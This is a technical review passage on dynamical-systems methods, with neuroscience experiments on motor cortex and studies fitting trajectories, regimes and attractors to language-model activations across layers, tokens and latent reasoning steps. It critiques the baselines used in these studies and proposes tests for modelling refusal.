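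Reversing the path is an especially demanding test. If the internal rule is dx/dt = Mx, the natural velocity at state x is Mx, but the reversed path needs −Mx at the same state. An input would have to supply −2Mx at every point on the path, half to cancel the natural movement and half to produce an equal movement the other way. A system that merely copied its inputs would not have this difficulty if the inputs could arrive in reverse order.

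This is stronger evidence than a good fit because the experiment could easily have contradicted the dynamical account. The experimenters rewarded an outcome that the account ruled out, and it still didn't happen. Monkeys can learn many new relations between neural activity and a cursor, which makes it less likely that they failed to understand what to do.

But the experiment doesn't show where the constraint comes from. It could come from connections within motor cortex or from a limit on the inputs that the monkey can send there. The experiment also covers only a limited period of practice. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) summarises the finding as showing that these patterns cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether they could change over weeks.

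### What a dynamical claim has to show

The word "dynamics" covers claims of very different strength, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population activity has structure of its own | A stronger result than in random data with the same tuning, smoothness and correlations | Elsayed and Cunningham on motor cortex |
| One rule describes the activity better than another | Better predictions on trials left out of the fit | Luo and colleagues on attractor theories |
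| The rule explains something the animal does | A correct prediction about behaviour | Luo and colleagues on clicks after commitment |
| The brain cannot easily do otherwise | Failure to leave the natural path when doing so earns a reward | Oby and colleagues on reversed activity |

The rival rules should include the simplest plausible ones, such as a one-dimensional state with a flexible curve for each neuron, or a system that only follows its inputs. If two rules predict equally well, as they did for prefrontal cortex, the researcher should report both and look for an experiment that would distinguish them. Measuring or randomising the inputs helps, as does analysing single trials when the claim concerns an event whose timing varies.

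The null data must go through every step the real data went through, including smoothing, averaging, subtraction of the mean and the choice of dimensions. Humphries shows that seemingly harmless choices about dimension reduction can make the reduced activity look like either the way a circuit computes or only a convenient summary. Researchers should therefore fix these choices in advance or show that the result holds under reasonable alternatives.

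Before running the analysis, the researcher should also name a result that would count against the rule. In motor cortex, for example, faster rotations during faster reaches would have counted against it.

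## Fitting trajectories through a model's layers

Depth is the easiest time axis to study in a language model, because every prompt passes through the same layers in the same order and researchers can record the activation after each one. Several groups have treated these sequences of activations as trajectories and looked for a rule that they follow. A trajectory is useful for describing refusal only if it predicts behaviour better than a static probe on the same data, and most of the studies did not make that comparison.

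### Why a layer resembles a step in time

A differential equation dx/dt = g(x, t) gives the velocity of a state at every moment. Euler's method follows it approximately by taking short, straight steps:

x(t+Δ) ≈ x(t) + Δ g(x(t), t).

With Δ = 1, this has the same form as the residual update h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

Discrete steps follow a continuous trajectory closely only when the steps are small. If dx/dt = −x and x starts at 1, its exact value after one unit of time is 0.37. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.35, but a single step of 1 gives 0. The steps in a language model are not especially small. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-3B, the typical change from one layer to the next was about a quarter of the activation's length.

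Because the weights change from layer to layer, g has to depend on t as well as x. Such an equation rules out very little, and it becomes a testable claim only if one rule works for many layers. Models also have a finite number of layers, so a researcher looking for an attractor can only check whether displacements shrink over the remaining layers.

The most serious difficulty is that the last token's vector is only part of the state. Llama models give a token the same starting vector wherever it appears, and every prompt in the refusal experiments ends with the same template token. The trajectories of harmful and harmless prompts at that token therefore start at the same point and separate only because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A rule that used only the last token's vector would have to give every prompt the same trajectory.

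### Rotations that a random walk would also produce

In their 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the activation at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, at 64 sublayers. They plotted the value of each of the activation's 4,096 entries against how fast it was changing with depth. The resulting paths made an average of 10.74 full turns, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers. They describe these paths as similar to unstable periodic orbits.

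Shuffling is not a fair null model here. Residual addition makes neighbouring values similar, and shuffling destroys this smoothness along with any rotation. The plot itself also favours rotation. While a value is rising, its gradient is positive and the point moves right in the upper half of the plot. While it is falling, the point moves left in the lower half. Almost any series that goes up and down will therefore circle clockwise. (Shuffling the values and then recalculating their gradients would not remove the circling, so the control probably shuffled the plotted points.)

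A random walk, in which every step adds an independent random number, is a better comparison. Suppose the steps are Gaussian and of equal average size, and the gradient at each point is half the difference between its two neighbours. The path then turns by 1/(4√2), or about 0.18, of a full turn from one segment to the next. A path of 64 points has 62 such changes of direction, which add up to about 11 full turns. The measured average is almost exactly what a sum of unrelated updates would produce, so it is not evidence of periodic orbits.

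The smooth curve that the activations follow after reduction to two dimensions has a similar problem. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that the kth principal component of a long random walk with n steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n).

The first component goes from 1 to −1, while the second goes from 1 to −1 and back to 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

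Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, used a fairer null model, a random walk with the same step lengths as the real trajectory but random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so a path of n equal steps is about √n times as long as the straight line between its ends. In BERT, an older model with 12 layers, the trajectories had more sharp turns and more nearly straight stretches than this null model predicts, and were longer relative to the straight line between their ends. The updates from successive layers are therefore related. This finding concerns general processing, though, and the study did not test whether the shape of a path predicts anything that a single activation does not.

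Fernando and Guitchounts also ran an intervention, which is more informative than the shape of a path. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation with a point from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. The state tended to return towards its normal path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0 or 31. At layer 31, though, almost no layers remained for it to recover. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but these results show the best recovery in the middle layers.

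The replacement also erased everything outside the plane, so a return to the usual path within the plane doesn't mean that the model recovered what it had computed about the prompt. The test used only one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", a computer's refusal in a film. The study didn't examine what Llama would have written next or include any other behavioural measure, and it made no comparison with a probe.

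### Predicting the cloud or the prompt

A rule can describe a large set of trajectories well and still say little about any one of them. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. They found that 256 of the 1,024 dimensions at each layer were enough to preserve most of the model's next-token predictions. They then modelled the movement from layer t to layer t+τ as a rotation, a stretch and random noise:

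x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ).

The columns of R are the main directions of the cloud of activations at each layer, and Λ contains the ratios between its widths. The variance of the noise w grows by about 20 per cent per layer.

A linear classifier could barely distinguish the predicted positions from the real ones, with accuracies between 46 and 61 per cent. But R and Λ come from the shape of the real cloud at both layers, so the predicted cloud has nearly the right shape by construction. For example, if two prompts have activations of 1 and −1 and swap places at the next layer, predicting that neither moves reproduces the cloud perfectly but is wrong about both prompts.

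A transformer is deterministic once the text is fixed, so the "noise" is whatever the linear rule fails to predict about each prompt's trajectory. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that an activation's true meaning may lie in this individual variation. If so, the difference between a prompt the model refuses and one it answers could be mostly in the part of the trajectory that the rule treats as random.

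Sarfati and colleagues' null models show that the average movement is learned. In GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories were almost straight and parallel, and the noise no longer followed the same pattern. In the trained model, strings of random tokens took a path close to that of ordinary text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The equation also fitted Llama 2 7B, but it failed at the last layer in Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.2 models. None of these tests concerns a behaviour, and the researchers did not compare their equation with a static probe.

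### How a small change passes through the layers

A layer's Jacobian describes how a small change in the layer's input affects its output. Researchers can calculate it from the network without fitting anything to recorded trajectories. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed a Jacobian for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, averaging over 1,000 passages.

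About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which the paper interprets as rotation at every depth. Large random matrices also have mostly complex eigenvalues. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average (√(2 × 4,096/π)), so nearly 99 per cent are complex. The residual connection adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which leaves this proportion unchanged.

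A more interesting result comes from multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers, which gives the effect of a small change at the first layer on the last. They measured how many directions this product transmits with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total squared strength that belongs to the ith direction. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. For Llama, the result was 6.7 out of 4,096. For OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 after. An untrained network keeps the architecture and the residual connections, so this comparison attributes the narrowing to training much more convincingly than shuffled layers could.

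Eigenvalues alone do not explain the narrowing. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks any vector. But the first application turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, and a network with few layers might end before the shrinking starts. This can happen when a matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Llama Jacobian but kept its eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from about 7 to 45. Researchers therefore can't rely on eigenvalues to predict whether a steering vector's effect will reach the output.

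These Jacobians also omit most of what attention does. The calculation took the last token's activation from a full passage, then passed it through each layer as if it were the only token. In a real prompt, changing a token's activation changes which earlier tokens it attends to, and so what information it receives. Leaving this out is a large omission for refusal. The study also measured sensitivity only in general processing, and didn't try to predict a behaviour or compare its method with a probe.

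### One linear rule for each topic

Kayal and Dashti tested whether a single rule could describe many layers. Their method comes from the theory of Koopman operators, which are linear rules for functions of a state. Suppose x_1 becomes 0.9x_1 at each step, and x_2 becomes 0.5x_2 + x_1². The x_1² term makes this rule nonlinear. But x_1² itself becomes 0.81x_1² at each step, so with x_1² included as a third quantity, all three follow a linear rule.

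The version that worked best added no extra functions, so it was an ordinary linear rule, h(l+1) ≈ Ah(l), restricted to 100 dimensions. Kayal and Dashti fitted a separate matrix A for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using 100 questions per subject. Each matrix applied to all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B.

They report that the rule explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, but this figure needs a baseline because consecutive activations are already similar. Their measure is one minus the squared relative error. On five subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 0.245, and an error of that size at one layer would score 0.94. The linear rule reduced the average error by 22 per cent, to 0.190. Each prediction also started from the true activation at the previous layer, so errors could not build up as they would in a forecast over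 many layers.

The directions on which each matrix acts most strongly gave every subject a "fingerprint". For 72 per cent of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to another subject in the same broad category, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. Fingerprints from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched 97 per cent of the time. Six other models gave similar results.

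The average activation for each subject might identify it just as well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test this or any other static description, or intervene on the directions they found. The topic of a question is also not a behaviour. A closer test for refusal would fit one matrix to prompts that the model refuses and another to prompts that it answers, then check which matrix better predicts the activations of a new prompt. This method would have to outperform a difference in means computed from the same data.

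### Learning from the order of the updates

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) compares trajectories with a static probe. The researchers gave a model a question and a proposed answer, then tried to tell from the model's activations whether the answer was correct. They began with fixed measures of the movement through the layers, including speed, acceleration, how sharply it turned and total length. Speed was the most useful, but no measure worked consistently across benchmarks and models, even though the researchers knew the correct answers when they looked for rules.

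They then trained a small recurrent network on the displacements,

d_t(l) = h_t(l+1) − h_t(l),

for every token t and layer l. The network reads all the displacements of the first token in layer order, then those of the second, and so on. The linear probe used only the answer's last token at the middle layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Damirchi and colleagues trained both methods on each of eight benchmarks in turn and tested them on the others. The recurrent network had the higher average every time, by between 0.8 and 11.7 percentage points.

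The recurrent network receives far more data than the probe and can learn non-linear patterns, so this comparison changes several things at once. Further tests separate some of these differences. The table shows average accuracy on benchmarks not used for training.

| Method | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
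| Displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Displacements in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Activations in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Using the order of the layers added between 3.6 and 6.1 points, which is the best evidence in these studies that a sequence through the layers contains something useful. The method that ignores order is also a different kind of network, so part of the gain may come from that. The case for displacements is weaker, because plain activations did better on ARC-Challenge, about equally well on ARC-Easy and worse on OpenBookQA.

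Damirchi and colleagues also trained the methods to detect toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, a set of examples that often contain no obvious slurs. On Llama, displacements scored 84.2 per cent, activations in order 82.0 and the probe 79.6. Displacements beat the probe on all four models, though on Qwen2.5-14B activations in order did even better. This is the closest result in this section to a safety application, but it classifies text the model reads rather than predicting what the model will do.

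### Movement without location

A displacement doesn't include its starting point, and the same displacement from different starting points can lead to different outcomes. In the one-number switch from the first section, states at 0.2 and −1.085 both move up by 0.096 on the next step, but the first eventually settles at 1 and the second at −1.

In August, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) made this objection to *Truth as a Trajectory* and repeated its comparison. This time the researchers chose the probe's layer using validation data and counted a question as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. The table gives average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks and three choices of training data.

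| Model | Linear probe | Displacements | Displacements and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

Displacements outperformed the probe only on Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B the two performed equally well, although Damirchi and colleagues had reported advantages of 9 to 17 points for displacements on that model, using a smaller set of benchmarks. The studies used different probe layers, benchmarks and scoring, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

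The last column adds two descriptions of location. One assigns the activations at the answer's last token to one of 128 learned regions. The other records the direction of the answer's activations at six layers, but not their length. Together they improved on the better of the other two methods by 8 to 14 points. Making the displacement network four times as wide still left a gap, so a larger classifier alone does not explain the gain.

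It may not come from combining movement with location either. In a version that scored each part separately, the six-layer direction reader alone answered 73.2 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 59.4 per cent for displacements alone and 75.1 per cent for all three parts together. On FACTOR-expert, a factual test, the direction reader alone scored 69.5 per cent and the combination only 57.2 per cent. Displacements were the best single part on one of the four datasets, VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim. The direction reader is close to a static probe that covers several layers, but the researchers did not train it on its own as a baseline.

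Both studies ask whether an answer that somebody else supplied is correct, so neither concerns a choice the model makes, such as whether to refuse. For refusal, a researcher could train three readers on the same prompts: a linear probe at the best single layer, a linear probe on the last token's activations at all layers together, and a recurrent network that takes those activations in order. The second can already use displacements, because

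v·(h(l+1) − h(l)) = v·h(l+1) − v·h(l),

which is a weighted sum of activations at two layers. Only if the third reader does better on new kinds of request is there a reason to describe refusal as a path through the layers and not as a readout from several of them.

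## Fitting trajectories through tokens and reasoning steps

A path through the layers has only a few dozen steps, and each step uses different weights. Generating text is closer to what dynamical models usually describe, because a language model applies the same weights at every token and can continue for thousands of tokens. Several groups have fitted dynamical models to activations recorded while a language model reasons, mostly on maths problems. The strength of their evidence depends on how they define the state and which simpler forecasts they compare against.

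### The stored context is the state

When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value from the token's vector. The key determines how much weight later tokens give it, and the value is the information they receive from it. Software stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token adds entries to the cache without changing the old ones.

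In a paper that treats language models as control systems, Pakniyat (2026) proves that the cache is an exact state. If X(n) is the cache after n tokens and w is the token just sampled, then

X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w) and z = η(X(n), w),

where z is the list of scores for the following token. The sampled token has to appear separately because the earlier text determines only its probability.

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose state grows without limit. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) uses the same description and treats the final-layer activation as a summary of the current step only. In GPT-2 small, the key-value cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, or about 19 million for a full context of 1,024 tokens, while the last token's activation at one layer has 768. Studies that follow only this activation,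 such as *Chaos in reason* (2026), can therefore miss differences that affect the next token. A smaller state may still be a good approximation. Oren and colleagues nearly matched the full model on some long tasks with an eighth of the cache, though that is still far more than one vector.

Pakniyat also proves that a model with a limited context must eventually repeat itself if it always picks the most likely token, because the number of texts that fit in its context is finite. For GPT-2 small that number is about 10^4,814, so the proof can't explain loops that appear after a few hundred tokens.

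### Persistence can come from the text

With fixed weights, the text determines the whole cache, so the text is also a complete state. Activations can therefore persist because of what the model has already written. Suppose a model writes only the letters A and B, repeating its last letter with probability 0.9, and its activation is 1 after an A and −1 after a B. The activation keeps the same value for ten tokens on average, so a switching model fitted to these activations would have two persistent regimes. But the regime depends only on the last letter, and replacing that letter changes the regime at once.

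Refusal could persist in the same way, since an apology at the start of an answer stays in the context while the model writes the rest. A fitted model should therefore have to beat forecasts made from the text alone. A powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any forecast made from activations, so in practice the fitted model should be compared with a small text classifier trained on the same examples.

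The model should also beat a single linear map and a forecast that repeats the last state, because both can score well even when there are no regimes. If a quantity has mean zero and constant variance, and its successive values have correlation ρ, the best linear map explains a share ρ² of its variance and repetition explains 2ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.7, these shares are 49 and 40 per cent.

### Four regimes in written reasoning

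Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treated each sentence of written reasoning as one time step. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence for eight models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. This gave about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 traces, or about four per trace. They discarded the smallest movements as jitter, which puts the prediction that the next state will repeat the current one at a disadvantage, because that prediction is most accurate when little changes.

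A single linear map explained about 51 per cent of the variance in the next activation, and its errors formed several clusters. Such clusters might suggest separate regimes. For example, if half of all sentences moved the activation by +1 and the other half by −1, the best single rule would predict no movement, and its errors would fall into two groups. Carson and Reisizadeh chose four regimes using criteria that penalise extra parameters. They did not test whether the clusters could also come from activations moving differently in different models or tasks.

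Their switching model has the form

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise,

where V contains 40 directions that capture about half of the variance, and z selects one of four regimes, each with its own M and b. The regime changes with fixed probabilities, unlike in the recurrent version, which Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*. The table shows the share of variance each version explained on held-out data.

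| Version | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Single linear map, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant movement | 0.35 |

(The paper's text gives 0.68 for the full model.) Regimes clearly improve the fit, but it is unclear whether they improve the forecast. The main text defines the regime probabilities using only past sentences, while the appendix calculates them from the whole trace. In the example with moves of +1 and −1, anyone who has seen the next move can assign it to the right group and then "predict" it perfectly, even if nothing beforehand indicated its direction.

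Carson and Reisizadeh did not compare their model with repetition or with the text alone. They suggested that the regimes correspond to phases such as systematic decomposition and failure loops, but did not check this against labelled sentences.

A second experiment, on misinformation, is closer to refusal because it asks whether a model gives in to pressure. Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B produced about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each on twelve themes, such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some traces contained adversarial prompts at planned steps. At every step, a separate question tested whether the model accepted the false claim:

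belief = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Most traces stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1. A model with three regimes (rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it) predicted the final outcome with 88 per cent accuracy for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma. The results table lists 68 and 65 per cent for a recurrent network and lower figures for a linear model, but the text gives a range of 62 to 78 per cent for these baselines.

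A reader would recognise these three regimes, unlike the four in the main experiment. But knowing which traces contained adversarial prompts might be enough to predict the outcome. If 90 per cent of those traces ended in acceptance and 90 per cent of the others in rejection, a forecast based only on whether a trace contained an adversarial prompt would be 90 per cent accurate. Carson and Reisizadeh did not report this comparison, or how early in a trace they made the forecast.

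### What reasoning training changes

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four base models with versions trained to reason. They split the written reasoning into sentences at punctuation marks and recorded the last token's activation at one layer. They then reduced these activations to a few dimensions with CEBRA, a method that neuroscientists developed for analysing neural recordings together with behaviour. CEBRA trains a network to minimise

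−log[exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))],

where z is the reduced version of one sentence's activation, z⁺ is that of a neighbouring sentence, and each z⁻ comes from a distant sentence or another problem. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Training CEBRA to place neighbouring sentences close together could itself create persistent regimes. To check, Harrasse and colleagues retrained it using random, non-adjacent sentences from the same trace as the positive pairs. With five regimes, the reasoning model still stayed in the same regime more often than its base model in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

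In the main comparison, they chose the number of regimes using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The table lists the effective number of regimes K, which gives less weight to rarely used regimes, and the probability p of staying in the same regime. The last column is the average distance between the model's transition probabilities and those of purely random switching.

| Model | K | p | p − 1/K | Reported distance |
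|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

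Persistence rose substantially only in Llama. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the distance in the last column, which rose in every pair. They interpret this as more differentiated transitions. But if staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than chance, the distance equals p − 1/K, and the values of this formula in the fourth column match the reported distances almost perfectly. The distance therefore adds little to p and K. In Qwen 14B it rose because the number of regimes nearly doubled, while persistence stayed about the same.

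Comparing persistence between models with different numbers of regimes is also risky. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into identical copies can lower the measured persistence without changing the predictions. Their better comparison fixes the number of regimes at five and uses only GSM8K maths problems that both versions solved. The average run in one regime grew from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences in Qwen 1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 in Qwen 14B. This supports the claim of greater persistence, but reasoning models may just write more sentences at each stage of a solution, which could be measured from the text alone.

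The switching model did not improve much on a single linear rule. Across six comparisons on two maths benchmarks, it explained between 3.5 and 11.6 percentage points more of the variance, and the gain was larger for the base model every time. If reasoning training made regimes more important, the reasoning-trained model would be more likely to show the larger gain. The paper mentions no held-out traces for this test, and it again infers the regimes from whole traces. It also does not compare the switching model with repetition or with the text alone.

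Shuffling the sentences made the switching model worse than the linear rule, so order matters, but shuffling also destroys the ordinary similarity between neighbouring sentences. For a stricter null model, one could generate smooth traces from a single linear rule and check whether the same procedure still selects several regimes.

Some regimes match recognisable behaviour. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role in the solution. In the Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68 per cent of those checking earlier work. Final answers mostly had their own regime, while sentences that planned or set up the problem were spread more widely across regimes. But the labels come from the text, so a simple classifier of the words might find the same groups.

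In the causal test, Harrasse and colleagues tried to move a base model towards the reasoning model's regimes. Every 20 tokens, they identified the nearest regime, looked up its most likely successor, and added a small vector to push the activation towards that successor. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, it answered between 22 and 60 per cent of these problems correctly at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

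Selecting failures in this way can produce much of the improvement by chance. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, and a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. The paper does not report new attempts without the intervention or attempts with a random push of the same size, so the effect of the regimes is unknown.

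In a more practical test, Harrasse and colleagues used the regimes early in a trace to help choose among four partial solutions. They gave each a score that combined several measures, including time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers, and completed the one with the best score. This beat ordinary majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, and by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. It is the best evidence that the method captures useful information about the outcome, but a score based on the text of the partial solutions might work as well.

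### Reasoning without written text

Some experimental models reason in hidden vectors before they write an answer. In COCONUT and CODI, the output vector returns as the next input without first becoming a word. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as

h(t) = F(x, e(1), …, e(t)) and e(t+1) = g(h(t)),

where x is the prompt, h(t) is the hidden "thought" and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned map. There is no random sampling between steps and no written reasoning in which persistence could reside. A dynamical description therefore fits more literally, although h(t) is still only part of the state, because attention also draws on the prompt and all the earlier thoughts.

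In July, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied six such steps in versions of COCONUT and CODI built on GPT-2 small. They measured the length of each step between thoughts, the cosine similarity between successive steps, and a quantity they call Lyapunov sensitivity:

λ(t) = log(‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖ / ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖).

The values were negative in CODI, so its steps became shorter, but COCONUT's value was sharply positive at the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves like a stable attractor and COCONUT like an unstable, expanding system.

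This measure can't support that conclusion. A true Lyapunov exponent describes how quickly two nearby trajectories separate, whereas λ compares the lengths of successive steps along one trajectory. The values of λ add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length to the first's. Under the chaotic rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), nearby states move apart by a factor of two per step on average, but x stays between 0 and 1, so the average of λ tends to zero over a long run. Six thoughts are also too few to show where a system would settle.

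The directions need a baseline too. CODI's successive steps mostly pointed in opposing directions, but this alone does not show a trajectory that keeps reversing. Successive steps between six unrelated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about −0.5, because each step starts where the last one ended. The study did not make this comparison or test whether one thought predicts the next.

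Aswal and colleagues ran a forecasting test that included the baseline the other studies lack. They tried to predict each thought from the one to five thoughts before it, using repetition of the last thought, a linear map, and a small neural network. On a task that involves following links in a graph, repetition did best for both COCONUT and CODI. On arithmetic, repetition failed and the neural network did best, with the linear map close behind. So CODI's thoughts were still changing substantially on arithmetic, although Duraipandian and colleagues described CODI as a stable attractor on the same kind of task.

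Removing the thoughts helps explain the difference. COCONUT's accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, while its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. CODI stayed at 80.0 per cent on the graph task and fell from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent on arithmetic. In these two models, the trajectory moved predictably on arithmetic, where the thoughts mattered.

Structure in the thoughts does not prove that a model uses them. Earlier researchers had found signs that COCONUT explores several paths through a graph at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that replaced the returning vectors with fixed, learned tokens, so the pattern can't be evidence for the feedback loop. Their forecasts predict the next hidden vector, not whether the final answer will be correct.

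### Applying the method to refusal

None of these studies models refusal, and the studies that followed refusal scores through written reasoning did not fit a rule for how the scores change. A researcher could combine the two approaches by resampling completions after every sentence, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, and forecasting the share that end in refusal.

After each sentence, the researcher would predict the share at a later sentence in four ways: assuming that it stays the same, applying a linear map to the current activation, running a small classifier on the text so far, and using a switching model that infers its regime only from past sentences. GPT-OSS-20B would be a good model to start with because its outcome settled only gradually on the prompts Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, which leaves more to forecast.

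## Testing a dynamical account by perturbing and steering the model

A rule can forecast undisturbed activity perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a quantity stays at 1 in every recording. Three different rules all predict this:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5,

x(t+1) = x(t),

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) − 0.5.

The three rules give different predictions once a researcher pushes the quantity to 1.4. Under the first rule it returns through 1.2 and 1.1, under the second it stays at 1.4, and under the third it moves away through 1.6 and 1.9. A push tests the rule in states that the system doesn't normally visit. Rewarding monkeys for reversing their neural activity was informative for the same reason.

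### What attractors predict

If refusal is an attractor, the effect of a small push should disappear after the push stops, while a push past some threshold should have a lasting effect. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper from 2026, adds that a behaviour of this kind should be harder to leave than to enter. Kelly proposes measuring this with the ratio

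A = R_out / R_in,

where R_in is the length of the smallest steering vector that starts the behaviour and R_out the length of the smallest one that ends it. The paper reports no measurements, but it sets out what four explanations of persistence predict:

| Why the behaviour persists | Ratio A | How it ends as the push grows |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply depends on the text so far | About 1 | Gradually |
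| Training reinforced entry more than exit | Above 1, but only for trained behaviours such as refusal | Gradually |
| The model's own words reinforce the behaviour | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The behaviour is an attractor | Above 1, even for neutral features such as verbosity | Abruptly, past a threshold |

The ratio A is less informative than this table suggests, because it measures how lopsided the basins are and would not detect two equal basins. The one-number switch from the first section has attractors at −1 and 1 with the boundary halfway between them, so a single push must exceed 1 in either direction and A is 1. Adding a steady input of 0.1 moves the attractors to −0.88 and 1.09 and the boundary to −0.21. Pushing the state up past the boundary then takes 0.67 and pushing it back takes 1.30, so A is about 1.9.

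A high ratio can also occur without attractors. Suppose steering adds to the log-odds of refusal, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas. If the log-odds are −1 before the model starts refusing and 4 afterwards, reaching even odds takes a push of 1 before refusal starts and 4 in the opposite direction afterwards. The exit from refusal even looks abrupt, because the first half of that push lowers the probability of refusal from 98 to 88 per cent and the second half lowers it to 50.

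A more informative test is to stop perturbing the model and check whether its behaviour returns to normal. A system without memory returns to normal after any perturbation, large or small. An attractor account predicts that the model will recover from small perturbations but stay changed after large ones.

### Measuring basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such regions in four open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They took an activation x and drew a circle through it:

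γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length one and u is a unit vector at right angles to it. Every point on the circle is as far from the origin as x. They then passed the points through a block of layers f and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed:

speed(θ) = ‖d f(γ(θ)) / dθ‖.

The layers keep neighbouring points relatively close together where the speed is low and pull them apart where it is high. A basin is a region of low speed surrounded by regions of higher speed.

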